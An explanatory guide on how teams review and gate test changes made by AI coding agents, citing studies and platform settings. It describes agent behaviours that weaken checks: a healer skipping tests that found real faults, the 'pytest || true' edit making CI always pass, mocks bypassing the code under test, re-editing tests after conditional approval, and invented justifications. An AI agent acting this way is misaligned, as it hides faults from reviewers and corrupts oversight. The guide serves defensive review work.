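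Interface tests click through a website as a customer would, and they often break when a button moves or gets a new label. Playwright includes an AI agent, the healer, that repairs them. According to Playwright, the healer replays the failing steps, looks for equivalent elements on the current page, suggests a patch and reruns the test until it passes or a limit stops the loop. The patch may change how the test finds an element, how long it waits, or the data it uses. debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* says the healer applies fixes directly to the test code and can also handle broken assertions. Playwright doesn't describe a step where a person approves the patch, so the pull request may be the first chance to reject it.

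If the healer classifies a failure as a fault in the website itself, it marks the test as skipped, according to a DEV Community walkthrough of the tool. A run can therefore pass even though a test has just found a broken checkout. A team that uses the healer should have each of these skips open a bug report with an owner, and should hold the merge until someone has read the report.

The evidence needed for a repaired test depends on what the healer changed. If it changed only how the test finds a button, the approver needs to see that the assertions are the same and that the test clicks the right button. A screenshot of that step is usually enough. For example, if a shop's "Pay now" button disappears and the healer picks "Pay later" instead, the test may pass even though customers can no longer pay immediately.

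Changes to test data or assertions need the same evidence as any other edit, including the old test's failure and a reason someone can check. Reviewers should also question longer waits. If the healer raises the limit for loading the payment page from 5 seconds to 30, the test will pass again, but the shop still has to decide whether its customers should wait that long.

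## Reviewing the change: what the approver reads and asks

In a talk on code review research, Bacchelli (2022) says that pull requests almost always list test files after the program files they test. Reviewers tend to follow the order of the list. According to slides by Bacchelli, reviewers in a 2017 study started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. An approver who reads the shop's pricing code first sees that the kettle now costs everyone £103, and then reads a test that expects that price.

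### A reading order for test changes

A better order for a pull request that changes tests is:

1. CI and configuration files, and fixtures that many tests share
2. Deleted and skipped tests
3. Edited assertions and regenerated snapshots
4. New tests
5. Program code

CI and configuration files come first because a change to them can make every green mark meaningless. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* also recommends reading these files before any program code, and treats anything that weakens CI as a reason to stop. It warns about one edit in particular, which adds a few characters to the command that runs the tests:

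```diff
-      run: pytest
+      run: pytest || true
```

The `||` means "if that fails, run this instead", and `true` is a command that always succeeds. The tests still run, but CI passes even if they fail. An approver who reads only the tests, however carefully, could therefore approve a program that fails them.

GitHub suggests that the approver ask four questions. Did a coverage threshold change? Did the agent remove, rename or skip any tests? Did CI stop running on pull requests or on forks (other people's copies of the repository)? Does any CI step now run only under a new condition? If any answer is yes, the author has to justify the change explicitly. This is a vendor's advice rather than a research finding, but the checks take only a minute or two.

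The approver looks for deleted and skipped tests next, because they can't be noticed by reading the tests that remain. An approver could read thirty sound tests without realizing that one for refunds had been deleted. Checking at this point also saves time, because the approver can send the change back without reading the rest if the author has no good reason for a deletion.

An edited expected value implies that either the shop's rules have changed or the old test was wrong. The approver should judge whether either is true before seeing the code that produces the new value. It helps to work out the value from the requirement first, because an approver who has just calculated that a non-member pays £108 for the £120 kettle is more likely to object to a test that expects £103.

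New tests don't remove any protection, so the approver can read them later. They show how the agent understood the task. If every new loyalty test uses a member, the agent may never have considered other customers, and the approver knows to check how the program handles them.

The approver already has a list of what the program code should do before reading it. GitHub advises reviewers to trace the most important path through the code from input to output, checking limits such as zero and empty values. Following a non-member's order through the shop's pricing code would expose the missing membership check.

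### Experiments on reviewing tests

Test files get less attention than program files in ordinary reviews. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects and interviewed 12 developers. Reviewers discussed test files less, especially when the same review also contained program files. The researchers found no justification for this in the projects' defects. When they ranked nine attributes of a file by how well each predicted that it would contain a defect, being a test file came last.

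When reviewers did discuss tests, they mainly raised coverage, maintainability, readability and the use of *mocks* (stand-ins for other parts of the program). A reviewer can comment on all of these without asking whether a test's expected value is right. The developers in the interviews also said they lacked context about the tests and that review tools made it hard to move between a test and the code it checks.

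*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on the order in which reviewers read tests and program code. About 90 developers (the paper gives both 92 and 93) completed 154 reviews of two Java changes with planted faults. The researchers randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions: tests first, program first, or program only. Developers who saw the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests and about the same share of the bugs in the program. But they reported fewer maintainability problems in the program, such as misleading names and functions that did too much.

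That trade-off suits an approval gate on test changes, where a faulty test does more harm than a badly named function. A team that also relies on this review to keep its program tidy should set aside separate time for that. The experiment used a small project of about 2,000 lines, with far more bugs than usual, and it predates coding agents. It compared only two orders, reviewing the tests first and reviewing the program first, so it doesn't support the order of the other steps.

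More recent studies have examined file order in general. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on the position of files in a Java review, reports that the effect of position probably extends to changes with more files. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compares alphabetical order with an order called Code Diff, which did better overall but not noticeably better for Java files. Neither study is about agents' test changes, so the 2019 experiment is more direct evidence for reading tests first.

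### Questions to ask of a single test

Suppose the agent adds this test for the loyalty discount:

```python
def test_member_discount(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(pricing, "loyalty_discount",
                        lambda customer: 5)
    basket = Basket(customer="Ana")
    basket.add("kettle", price=120)
    assert basket.total() == 103
```

The program has a function, `loyalty_discount`, that looks up whether a customer is a member and returns the discount. Pytest's `monkeypatch` replaces it during the test with a mock that always returns 5. The test has a clear name, a precise assertion and the right expected value, and it passes. Five questions reveal its flaw:

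| Question | Answer for this test |
|---|---|
| Which rule does it check? | Members get a further £5 off |
| Where does the expected value come from? | The pricing rules: 10% off £120 leaves £108, and £5 off that leaves £103 |
| Does it run the code that applies the rule? | No, because the mock replaces the membership check |
| Which mistake in the program would make it fail? | Leaving out the 10% discount, for example, but not giving £5 off to everyone |
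| Which nearby case does no test check? | A customer who isn't a member |

The mock is reason enough to send the test back, because the test would pass whether or not Ana was a member. Mocks are often legitimate, for instance to avoid charging a real card, but they shouldn't replace the code the test is supposed to check.

If the approver can't state the rule in one sentence, the test may check several rules, and the author should split it. The approver should also name a specific mistake that would make the test fail. If the pull request includes mutation results, they supply examples. For an edited or deleted test, the approver should also ask which mistakes the old version would have caught that the remaining tests will miss.

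Asking about nearby cases takes more knowledge of the business than of Python. GitHub points out that an agent has no information about a team's past incidents or about constraints not recorded in the repository. A reviewer who remembers a complaint about refunds on discounted orders can ask for a test of that case.

### What reviewers say they do, and what experiments show

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for the AI-authored ones.

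Respondents also described a different basis for approving AI-authored changes. For these changes, 55.2% said they were most often satisfied by being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes. The share who relied mainly on tests of the risky behaviour was lower for AI-authored changes (23.8% against 41.0%). Yet more respondents said they ran or inspected tests to check difficult logic when an AI had written it (65.0% against 52.1%). These findings are compatible because a reviewer can use tests to investigate a change without accepting a pass as proof. This approach particularly suits test changes, since a pass on a test that the agent has just edited proves very little.

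These habits are self-reported, and the researchers did not observe any reviews. People may describe the review they think they ought to do, and asking about human and AI authors side by side may encourage them to report a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey with this problem, found that respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even when CI had passed. For added tests, 81 respondents rated the AI revision lower than the human one and 39 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and asked about additional human explanation, so its researchers treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of authorship.

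In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject one proposed revision. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on how well participants judged the revision, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex.

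This is a reason not to assume that reviewers who say they are stricter with AI-authored work will catch more of its faults. It doesn't prove that labels have no effect, and accepting one suggestion is a much smaller decision than approving a pull request from a known colleague. The result on complexity is more useful in practice. If a test needs long set-up and several mocks, the approver should ask for a simpler version before judging it.

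Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found a benefit from telling people that an AI had written the code they were checking. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, faulty Java code from GitHub's Copilot and told half of them where it came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.042), and reported more effort. They also seemed to search the code more, though the evidence was weaker. Participants who weren't told often didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

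The participants in that study knew they had to find and repair faults, whereas a busy approver may be looking for a reason to say yes. The sample was also small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that as agents write more of the code, reviewers may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. A team should therefore disclose AI authorship but ask the same questions of every test change, whoever wrote it.

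### What an AI reviewer can add

An AI reviewer is a model that examines a pull request and posts comments or a verdict. For test changes, the most useful thing to ask it for is a list that a person can check against the diff:

- every assertion that the change removes or loosens
- every changed expected value, with the old and new figures
- every test that the change deletes or skips
- every mock that replaces the code under test

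A summary can help the approver navigate a long pull request, but it shouldn't be the reason for approval. GitHub describes AI review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review.

An AI reviewer may not save much time. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, point out that people would still have to inspect the code and also check the problems the tool reports. A short list of changed assertions, though, takes less checking than general advice about code quality.

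AI systems already review AI-written pull requests on a large scale. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.83 million agent-authored pull requests on GitHub in data from January 2024 to April 2026. They found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 of those reviewed, about 84%, the same product had written and reviewed the pull request.

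Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products, by an average of 58% to 65%. The effect was small or negligible by the researchers' measures and came mainly from a minority of pull requests with many comments. Comment counts also can't show whether the comments were right or which faults the reviewer missed.

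The case against counting an AI reviewer as an independent approver therefore rests on reasoning rather than on these data. A second reviewer is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 test changes contain a wrong expected value and an AI reviewer misses 20% of such errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the author's, it misses 10 of the 50. But if 30 of the errors come from a misreading that the author and reviewer share, it misses all 30 plus 20% of the other 20, for a total of 34.

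An AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent is more likely to share its misreadings, because both have the same training and may interpret an ambiguous rule in the same way. Choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee a different model, since two products may run on the same one. Sharing context has a similar effect even when the models differ. If the agent writes in the pull request description that all customers now get £5 off, an AI reviewer that relies on that description has no reason to question £103.

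A team can reduce the problem by starting the AI reviewer in a fresh session and giving it the requirement, the old tests and the diff, without the agent's explanation. A model from another company may help too, although the one in Sion and April's experiment did no better than the builder's own tests. Shared errors matter much less when the AI reviewer objects, because a person can check in seconds whether, for example, an assertion has disappeared. To check an AI's approval, the person has to review the change again.

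### Deciding, and what an approval means

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what they usually do when part of a change is probably right but they can't verify it in the time available:

| Action | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

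The remaining 5% or so said it varied. The rise in blocking is the largest change, but the author can't tell from a block alone what to do next.

For a test change, the approver has four possible decisions:

- *Approve*, if every changed expectation matches a requirement and every lost check has an acceptable reason.
- *Reject*, if the change contradicts a requirement or weakens a test without good reason. For a test that makes non-members pay £103, the approver should cite the pricing rule that it breaks.
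- *Ask for evidence*, if the change may be right but something is missing. "Run the old refund test on the new program and attach the result" is a better request than "please add more tests".
- *Pass it on*, if the approver understands the test but doesn't know the requirement. An excellent Python developer may have no idea whether the shop ended its discount last week, and should ask whoever sets the prices.

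Only 16.5% of respondents would usually ask another reviewer about an AI-authored change. That is probably too few when the change alters a test's expected values, because reviewers often can't tell from the code alone whether the new values are correct.

Approving a test change while recording a doubt about it is a poor choice. The weakened test takes effect as soon as the change merges, and few people will look at the closed pull request again and see the doubt.

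The approver vouches that they have read the test changes in the version that will merge, can name the requirement behind each changed expectation, and accept the reason for every check the team loses. They don't vouch that the program has no faults or that tests outside the pull request are sound.

The person who instructed the agent has a separate responsibility to be able to explain the change. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers which two things they most wanted to see before starting. For AI-authored changes, 33.9% chose a statement of ownership, worded "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16.3% for human-authored ones. A named maintenance owner was no more popular for AI-authored changes (12.6% against 13.8%). Respondents seem to want someone to accept responsibility for the change, not just to be named as its owner. If nobody can explain why the agent changed a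 test, the approver should not have to work it out.

Approvals without a written comment are becoming more common, and they leave no record of what the approver checked. They don't necessarily mean the code is good, either. Studies cited by Agarwal and colleagues did not find that code quality explained why some agents' pull requests merged without comments. For the loyalty discount, a sufficient comment would be: "Checked against the pricing rules. Members pay £103 for the kettle and non-members still pay £108. I haven't reviewed the database changes."

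## Keeping the review load within what reviewers can do

An approver might take 15 minutes to work out the kettle's price from the pricing rules, read the old test's failure message and write a useful comment. An agent can often produce another test change in less time. If changes keep arriving faster than people can check them, the team either lets them wait or checks them less carefully, and careless approvals are harder to notice than a long queue.

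### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the best field evidence of what happens next. It covers a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-created work.

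| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with only a silent approval from a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

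The load per reviewer doubled. Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of how the extra pull requests were handled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 after. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave about twice as many silent approvals.

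The company's overall waiting times showed only part of this. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because fewer pull requests received detailed review, which was still slow.

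AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is a correlation, and the labelled pull requests may have involved harder work. But it gives a team no reason to assume that an agent's change needs less review time than a colleague's.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

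Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests as human review decreased. After an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These pull request authors seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

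A falling share of reverts can also hide a rise in their number. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer's reverts had risen by 40% and their pull requests by 80%, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests.

The revert rate is even less informative for test changes, because a weakened test rarely causes a revert by itself. Weakening a test can lower the rate, because tests are one of the main ways developers notice the faults they revert. The search for bug fixes would also miss much of this harm, because it covered only fixes by the same author within 14 days.

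### Review in open-source projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI agents alone reviewed 58.8% of the other 12,975, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both took part in 31.1%. The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, apparently a misprint of the count, 4,034, which is 31.1% of 12,975.

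The 61.4% overstates the lack of review, because Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that were approved without comment. Within the same repositories, they found that a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, so light review seems to be usual in these projects rather than a response to agents. The data may also be out of date, since they appear to be the same pull requests that Haque and colleagues searched for tests, which run only to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' merged work had become much more common by early 2026.

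In the shared repositories, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A team that measures review by human comments should leave these instructions out.

Reviewing an agent's code also takes slightly more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects. Conversations started by human reviewers averaged 1.76 comments when the code was written by a human and 11.8% more when it was written by an agent. That is about one extra comment in every five conversations, on top of any rise in the number of pull requests.

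*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The figures are self-reported, apparently by the same people who answered the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two surveys aren't independent evidence.

### Working out a team's capacity

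A team can estimate whether its reviewers are overloaded by comparing the number of test changes they receive with the number they can review carefully. If 12 reviewers each have 45 minutes a day for test changes and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the team can review 12 × 45 ÷ 15 = 36 changes a day. The 45 minutes is a plausible assumption. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code of all kinds (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

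If 60 test changes arrive each day, the backlog grows by 24 a day. After a five-day week it reaches 120, which would take more than three days to clear even if nothing new arrived. To review all 60, the team would need 20 reviewers, or 75 minutes a day from each of the 12, or reviews that take 9 minutes instead of 15. If the team does nothing, reviews will probably get shorter, because that is the only one of these changes that can happen without anyone deciding on it.

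Cutting arrivals to 36 a day would not be enough. Changes arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't save the time left over on a quiet day for a busy one. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

where u is the share of the available review time in use. At 80% use, the wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 review times. At 95%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The model assumes a single reviewer who takes changes in order, a steady average rate of arrivals, arrivals that are random and independent, and review times that vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones). Real queues differ. Agents often submit changes in bursts, which lengthens the waits, and reviews of similar length shorten them.

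| Share of review time in use | Average wait with one reviewer | The same wait at 45 minutes of reviewing a day | Average wait when 12 reviewers share a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 review times | 1.3 working days | 0.15 review times |
| 90% | 9 review times | 3 working days | 0.5 review times |
| 95% | 19 review times | 6.3 working days | 1.3 review times |

The last column uses the same assumptions, except that any free reviewer can take the next change. Sharing a queue makes the wait much shorter, but only for changes that any of the 12 reviewers can judge. If only one person knows the pricing rules, changes to pricing tests wait as long as the single-reviewer columns show, even when other reviewers are free.

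At 80% of reviewer capacity, the team can send its reviewers about 29 changes a day and has to handle the other 31 another way.

### Adding an AI reviewer

There is only weak evidence that AI reviewers, the obvious remedy, reduce people's workload. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, because developers who are struggling may be more likely to try them.

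Reading an AI reviewer's suggestions also takes time. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. For AI suggestions about testing, the rate was 7.6%, so a developer would read about 13 for each one adopted. Of the 383 rejected AI suggestions with replies that the researchers examined, 28.7% were wrong and 24.0% were about problems the developer had fixed another way. The data end in November 2025, and current tools may do better.

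AI review may also change what people look for. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI made this possible by clearing up low-level problems first. That works for formatting errors and missing null checks. Changing 108 to 103 also looks like a low-level edit, but only someone who knows what the shop intends to charge can judge it.

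### Returning incomplete changes automatically

A script can send a change back before anyone reads it if CI fails, the results of the old tests are missing, or the change edits an expected result without saying where the new one comes from. Reviewers already apply similar rules by hand. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 66.5% said they wanted tests or CI to pass before they looked at an AI-authored pull request, and 64.9% said a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip it.

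A script that returns changes with missing evidence avoids the reviews that would have ended in "please attach the results". Most of these changes will be resubmitted and still need a review. Suppose 12 of the team's 60 daily reviews are second looks at changes that a reviewer sent back for missing evidence. If the script catches these changes on their first submission, people review each of them only once, and the load falls to 48 reviews a day.

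However, the script will sometimes delay a good change over a formality. It also can't distinguish a real reason from an invented one, so an agent may learn to fill in the required field with plausible text.

Some researchers want to screen changes by predicted review effort. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which pull requests would attract the most reviews and comments, using features such as size and file type. The 20% that it ranked highest included 69% of those that drew the most. Given one high-effort and one ordinary pull request, it ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, but only about 83% of the time in repositories it had not seen. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the information available when a pull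 request opens explains comment counts and merge times only modestly, and recommends using such models only for advice.

A more basic objection for test changes is that these models predict how much discussion a change will cause, not how much harm it could do. The one-digit edit to the kettle test would probably rank near the bottom. A team could use the score to ask for a large change to be split up, but not to decide which test changes get a careful review.

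### Limiting size and number

Size limits have some support from reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 51.0% of reviewers said they were more likely to defer a very large AI-authored pull request that wasn't divided into clear parts. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging AI-authored pull requests that add more than 500 lines.

Splitting a finished change can create new problems. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes her team at Google trying to split a huge pull request. The first part couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, which still needed review by someone in another time zone. By the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. This is one engineer's account on a site that sells AI tools, but it suggests applying the limit when the agent receives its task.

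Line counts are also a poor measure of how much work it takes to review a test change. Regenerating one snapshot may alter 2,000 lines that a script can check, while ten one-digit edits to expected prices may each need a separate decision. A limit on the number of changed expectations would reflect the reviewer's work more closely.

A team can also limit how many pull requests are open at once. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 17.5% of the 171 usable answers about team rules proposed controls on volume or queues, including a soft limit on one contributor's open AI-authored pull requests. These answers were opinions, not measured results. Over a long period, the average time a pull request stays open equals the average number open divided by the average number finished each day. If the team finishes 29 a day and never has more than 58 open, a pull request stays open for at most two days on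 average.

The limit on pull requests should apply to each developer rather than each agent, because one developer can start many agents. One drawback is that some changes will wait on developers' own machines instead of in the repository, and become outdated as the shared code changes. Another is that allowing an agent only three pull requests encourages larger ones, so the limit works only if the size of each pull request is also limited.

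### Grouping changes and sharing the work

A script that removes the expected difference from regenerated snapshots can also work across several pull requests. If agents open 12 pull requests that each rename the help centre in a few tests, the reviewer can judge the new name once instead of reading the same edit 12 times.

For the invented team, grouping 12 reviews into 3 would save 9. If another 10 changes don't need a person's approval, the daily load falls from 48 reviews to the target of 29. But the three group reviews may take longer than 15 minutes each, which would make the real saving smaller. One wrong approval would also let in every change in the group. None of the studies above tested grouping, so a team should begin with changes that a script can compare exactly.

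In a rotation, reviewers take turns on duty for test changes, so each of them has days without interruptions. Judging by the queueing model, a shared queue also moves much faster than 12 separate ones. The drawback is that the person on duty may know little about the code. They can review changes to tests for date formats and help pages, but a change to a payment test still has to go to someone who knows the payment rules. Training a second person in those rules would shorten the queue for payment tests more than adding five people to the rota.

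Constant small requests led developers on Boonstra's team to click "Approve" by reflex. The team introduced quiet hours so that requests don't arrive in the evening or at weekends. To avoid 12-hour delays between time zones, it also began approving pull requests on condition that the tests pass. Conditional approval is dangerous for test changes, because an agent could meet the condition by editing the tests again after the approval.

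### Making the requester check first

The developer who instructed the agent knows the task and can often spot a wrong expectation quickly. Newman and colleagues found that the strategies developers rated most helpful included moving review work to pull request authors and tools, and getting support and resources for reviewing from their organisation. The researchers recommend that authors work through an AI review before submitting a pull request. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 55.6% of respondents said that before reviewing a change from a newcomer who seemed to have submitted AI output without much involvement, they would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it.

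For a test change, the requester could list every changed expectation and explain where its new value came from. If this shortens an average review from 15 minutes to 12, the team's capacity rises from 36 changes a day to 45. But it increases the total work, because checking 60 changes at five minutes each takes requesters 300 minutes a day and saves reviewers at most 180. It can still be worthwhile, because reviewers' time is scarcer and developers who must spend five minutes on each change may submit fewer of them. The approver still has to check each change independently.

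### Signs of overload

A team can look for overload in data that most repositories already hold.

| Sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Time between opening the change for review and approving it, compared with its size | The approver read the change earlier, for example while working with the agent |
| More silent approvals | Silent approvals per reviewer per month, and their share of all human reviews | The changes have become simpler |
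| A growing queue | Number of open test changes, and the age of the oldest tenth | A release or holiday has caused a brief backlog |
| Commented reviews slowing down | Waiting time for changes with a written human comment, separate from the rest | Reviewers now comment only on the hardest changes |

Fast approvals need the most care to interpret. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged within a minute of opening, too quickly for anyone to have read much of the change on the pull request page. But they attribute about 98% of these merges to Codex, and 1% or less of the pull requests from Devin and GitHub's Copilot merged that quickly. Differences that large probably reflect how people use each product, so a team should compare approval times for the same agent and the same kind of change from month to month.

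Whether silent approvals appear to be increasing can depend on the denominator. At the company that He and colleagues studied, they rose from about 56% to about 69% of the pull requests that a person reviewed, but stayed at about 50% of all pull requests. A chart of their share of all pull requests would not have shown the increase.

These signs show that reviewers have less time for each change, but they don't measure how many faults reviewers miss. A team can find that out only by testing the approval step itself. If the queue and the number of silent approvals per reviewer both rise for several weeks, the team can lower the limit on open test changes until reviewers catch up, without waiting for the result of that test. Asking the same 12 people to review faster would make their approvals less reliable.

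## Enforcing the approval rule in the repository and in CI

Developers can merge changes without approval if the rule exists only in a team handbook. To enforce it, an administrator has to turn it into settings that the repository applies to every change. This section describes the settings in GitHub and GitLab, two code-hosting platforms, as documented between May and September 2026. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request.

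### From a written rule to a blocked merge

The settings apply to a *protected branch*, usually the main branch, which holds the shared code. On GitHub, an administrator can protect it with a branch protection rule or a *ruleset*. Rulesets are usually the better choice because several can apply at once, and each explicitly lists who may bypass it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, only one branch protection rule can apply at a time, and by default it exempts administrators.

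An administrator can build the gate in seven steps:

1. *Require a pull request.* Otherwise anyone with write access can push a change straight to the main branch.
2. *Require approvals.* The administrator sets how many people with write access must approve.
3. *Require approval from code owners.* A file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for each folder, so a change to a pricing test needs someone who knows the prices.
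4. *Cancel approvals when the diff changes.* GitHub records the diff that each reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if the diff later differs.
5. *Require someone else to approve the latest push.* A reviewer who adds a fix to the pull request can't then be the only person to approve that fix.
6. *Require checks to pass.* GitHub blocks the merge until the named CI checks have finished without failing.
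7. *Add a merge queue.* GitHub tests each change together with those ahead of it in the queue before merging it.

Naming code owners has no effect on merging unless the administrator also requires their approval. Even then, if a line in the code owners file names two owners, approval from either is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer setting that can require a set number of approvals from a particular team for particular files, such as two from the payments team for payment tests.

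Step 4 is important for tests because a one-digit edit can reverse what the reviewer approved. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security group, warns that without this setting a developer can merge code that differs from what the reviewer saw. The setting also creates work, because bringing a branch up to date can alter its diff, and the reviewer then has to approve again. GitHub offers step 5 alone as a compromise for pull requests that need many reviews, but a team that relies on approval of test changes should use both.

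GitHub accepts a required check that was skipped, so a test job that never ran may not block the merge. Anyone with write access, including a connected program, can also set a required check's result unless the administrator names the app that must supply it.

A merge queue catches changes that pass their tests separately but fail when combined. Suppose one pull request raises the shop's discount from 10% to 15% and updates its tests, while another adds a test that still expects £108 for a £120 order. Both pass against the current main branch. If the discount change is ahead in the queue, GitHub runs the new test against it and finds the failure before the second pull request merges, but the queue doesn't require anyone to decide which price is right.

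GitLab's defaults differ from GitHub's, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*. The settings require a paid plan, Premium or Ultimate.

| Question | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Can the author's own approval count? | No | No, unless someone changes the default |
| Can a person who added commits approve? | Yes, but step 5 requires someone else to approve the latest push | Yes, by default |
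| Does a new change cancel approvals? | Only if an administrator turns this on | Yes, by default |
| Can developers alter the approval rule for one request? | No, unless they have permission to edit the repository's rules | Yes, by default |

On GitLab, the default in the last row is the first one to change. While it remains, a merge request's author can edit the approval rule for that request, so the project's rule isn't binding. GitLab can also cancel only the approvals of code owners whose files changed, which avoids repeated reviews. Cancelling all approvals is safer, because otherwise the pricing team's approval of a test would remain after a change to the code under test if someone else owns that code.

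### Separation of duties when an agent is the author

*Separation of duties* means that the person who makes a change can't also approve it. Platforms enforce this by comparing accounts, but the check can fail when an agent has its own account. Suppose Sam, a developer at the shop, tells an agent to add the loyalty discount, and the agent opens the pull request under its own account. The platform may then treat Sam as an independent reviewer of work that he requested.

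When someone asks GitHub's Copilot cloud agent for a change, their own approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it, according to the September 2026 version of GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The May version is more explicit that the requester can approve the change but the approval isn't counted. According to a June page on the agent's risks, GitHub prevents the requester from approving at all. In both cases, someone else must give the required approval.

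The agent's commits name Copilot as author and the requester as co-author. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and it can push to only one branch. If it runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes its pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them.

GitLab keeps the person who made the request as the author of the merge request, even when a service account does the work. GitLab's *Composite Identity* explains that if the service account were the author, the requester could approve the agent's work. GitLab's *Composite identity*, a separate page, describes a token that combines the two identities and limits the agent to what both may access. Scheduled automations are an exception because they run with no human user, so the team should treat whoever set up the schedule as the requester.

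When a developer uses a third-party agent, the account that opens the pull request determines whether the developer can approve it. If the agent runs on the developer's laptop under their account, the developer is the author and can't approve the pull request. If the agent uses an ordinary bot account, the platform may count the developer's approval like anyone else's. To prevent this, the team can have the agent open pull requests under the developer's account, or add a required check that doesn't count the developer's approval.

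#### Whether an AI review counts

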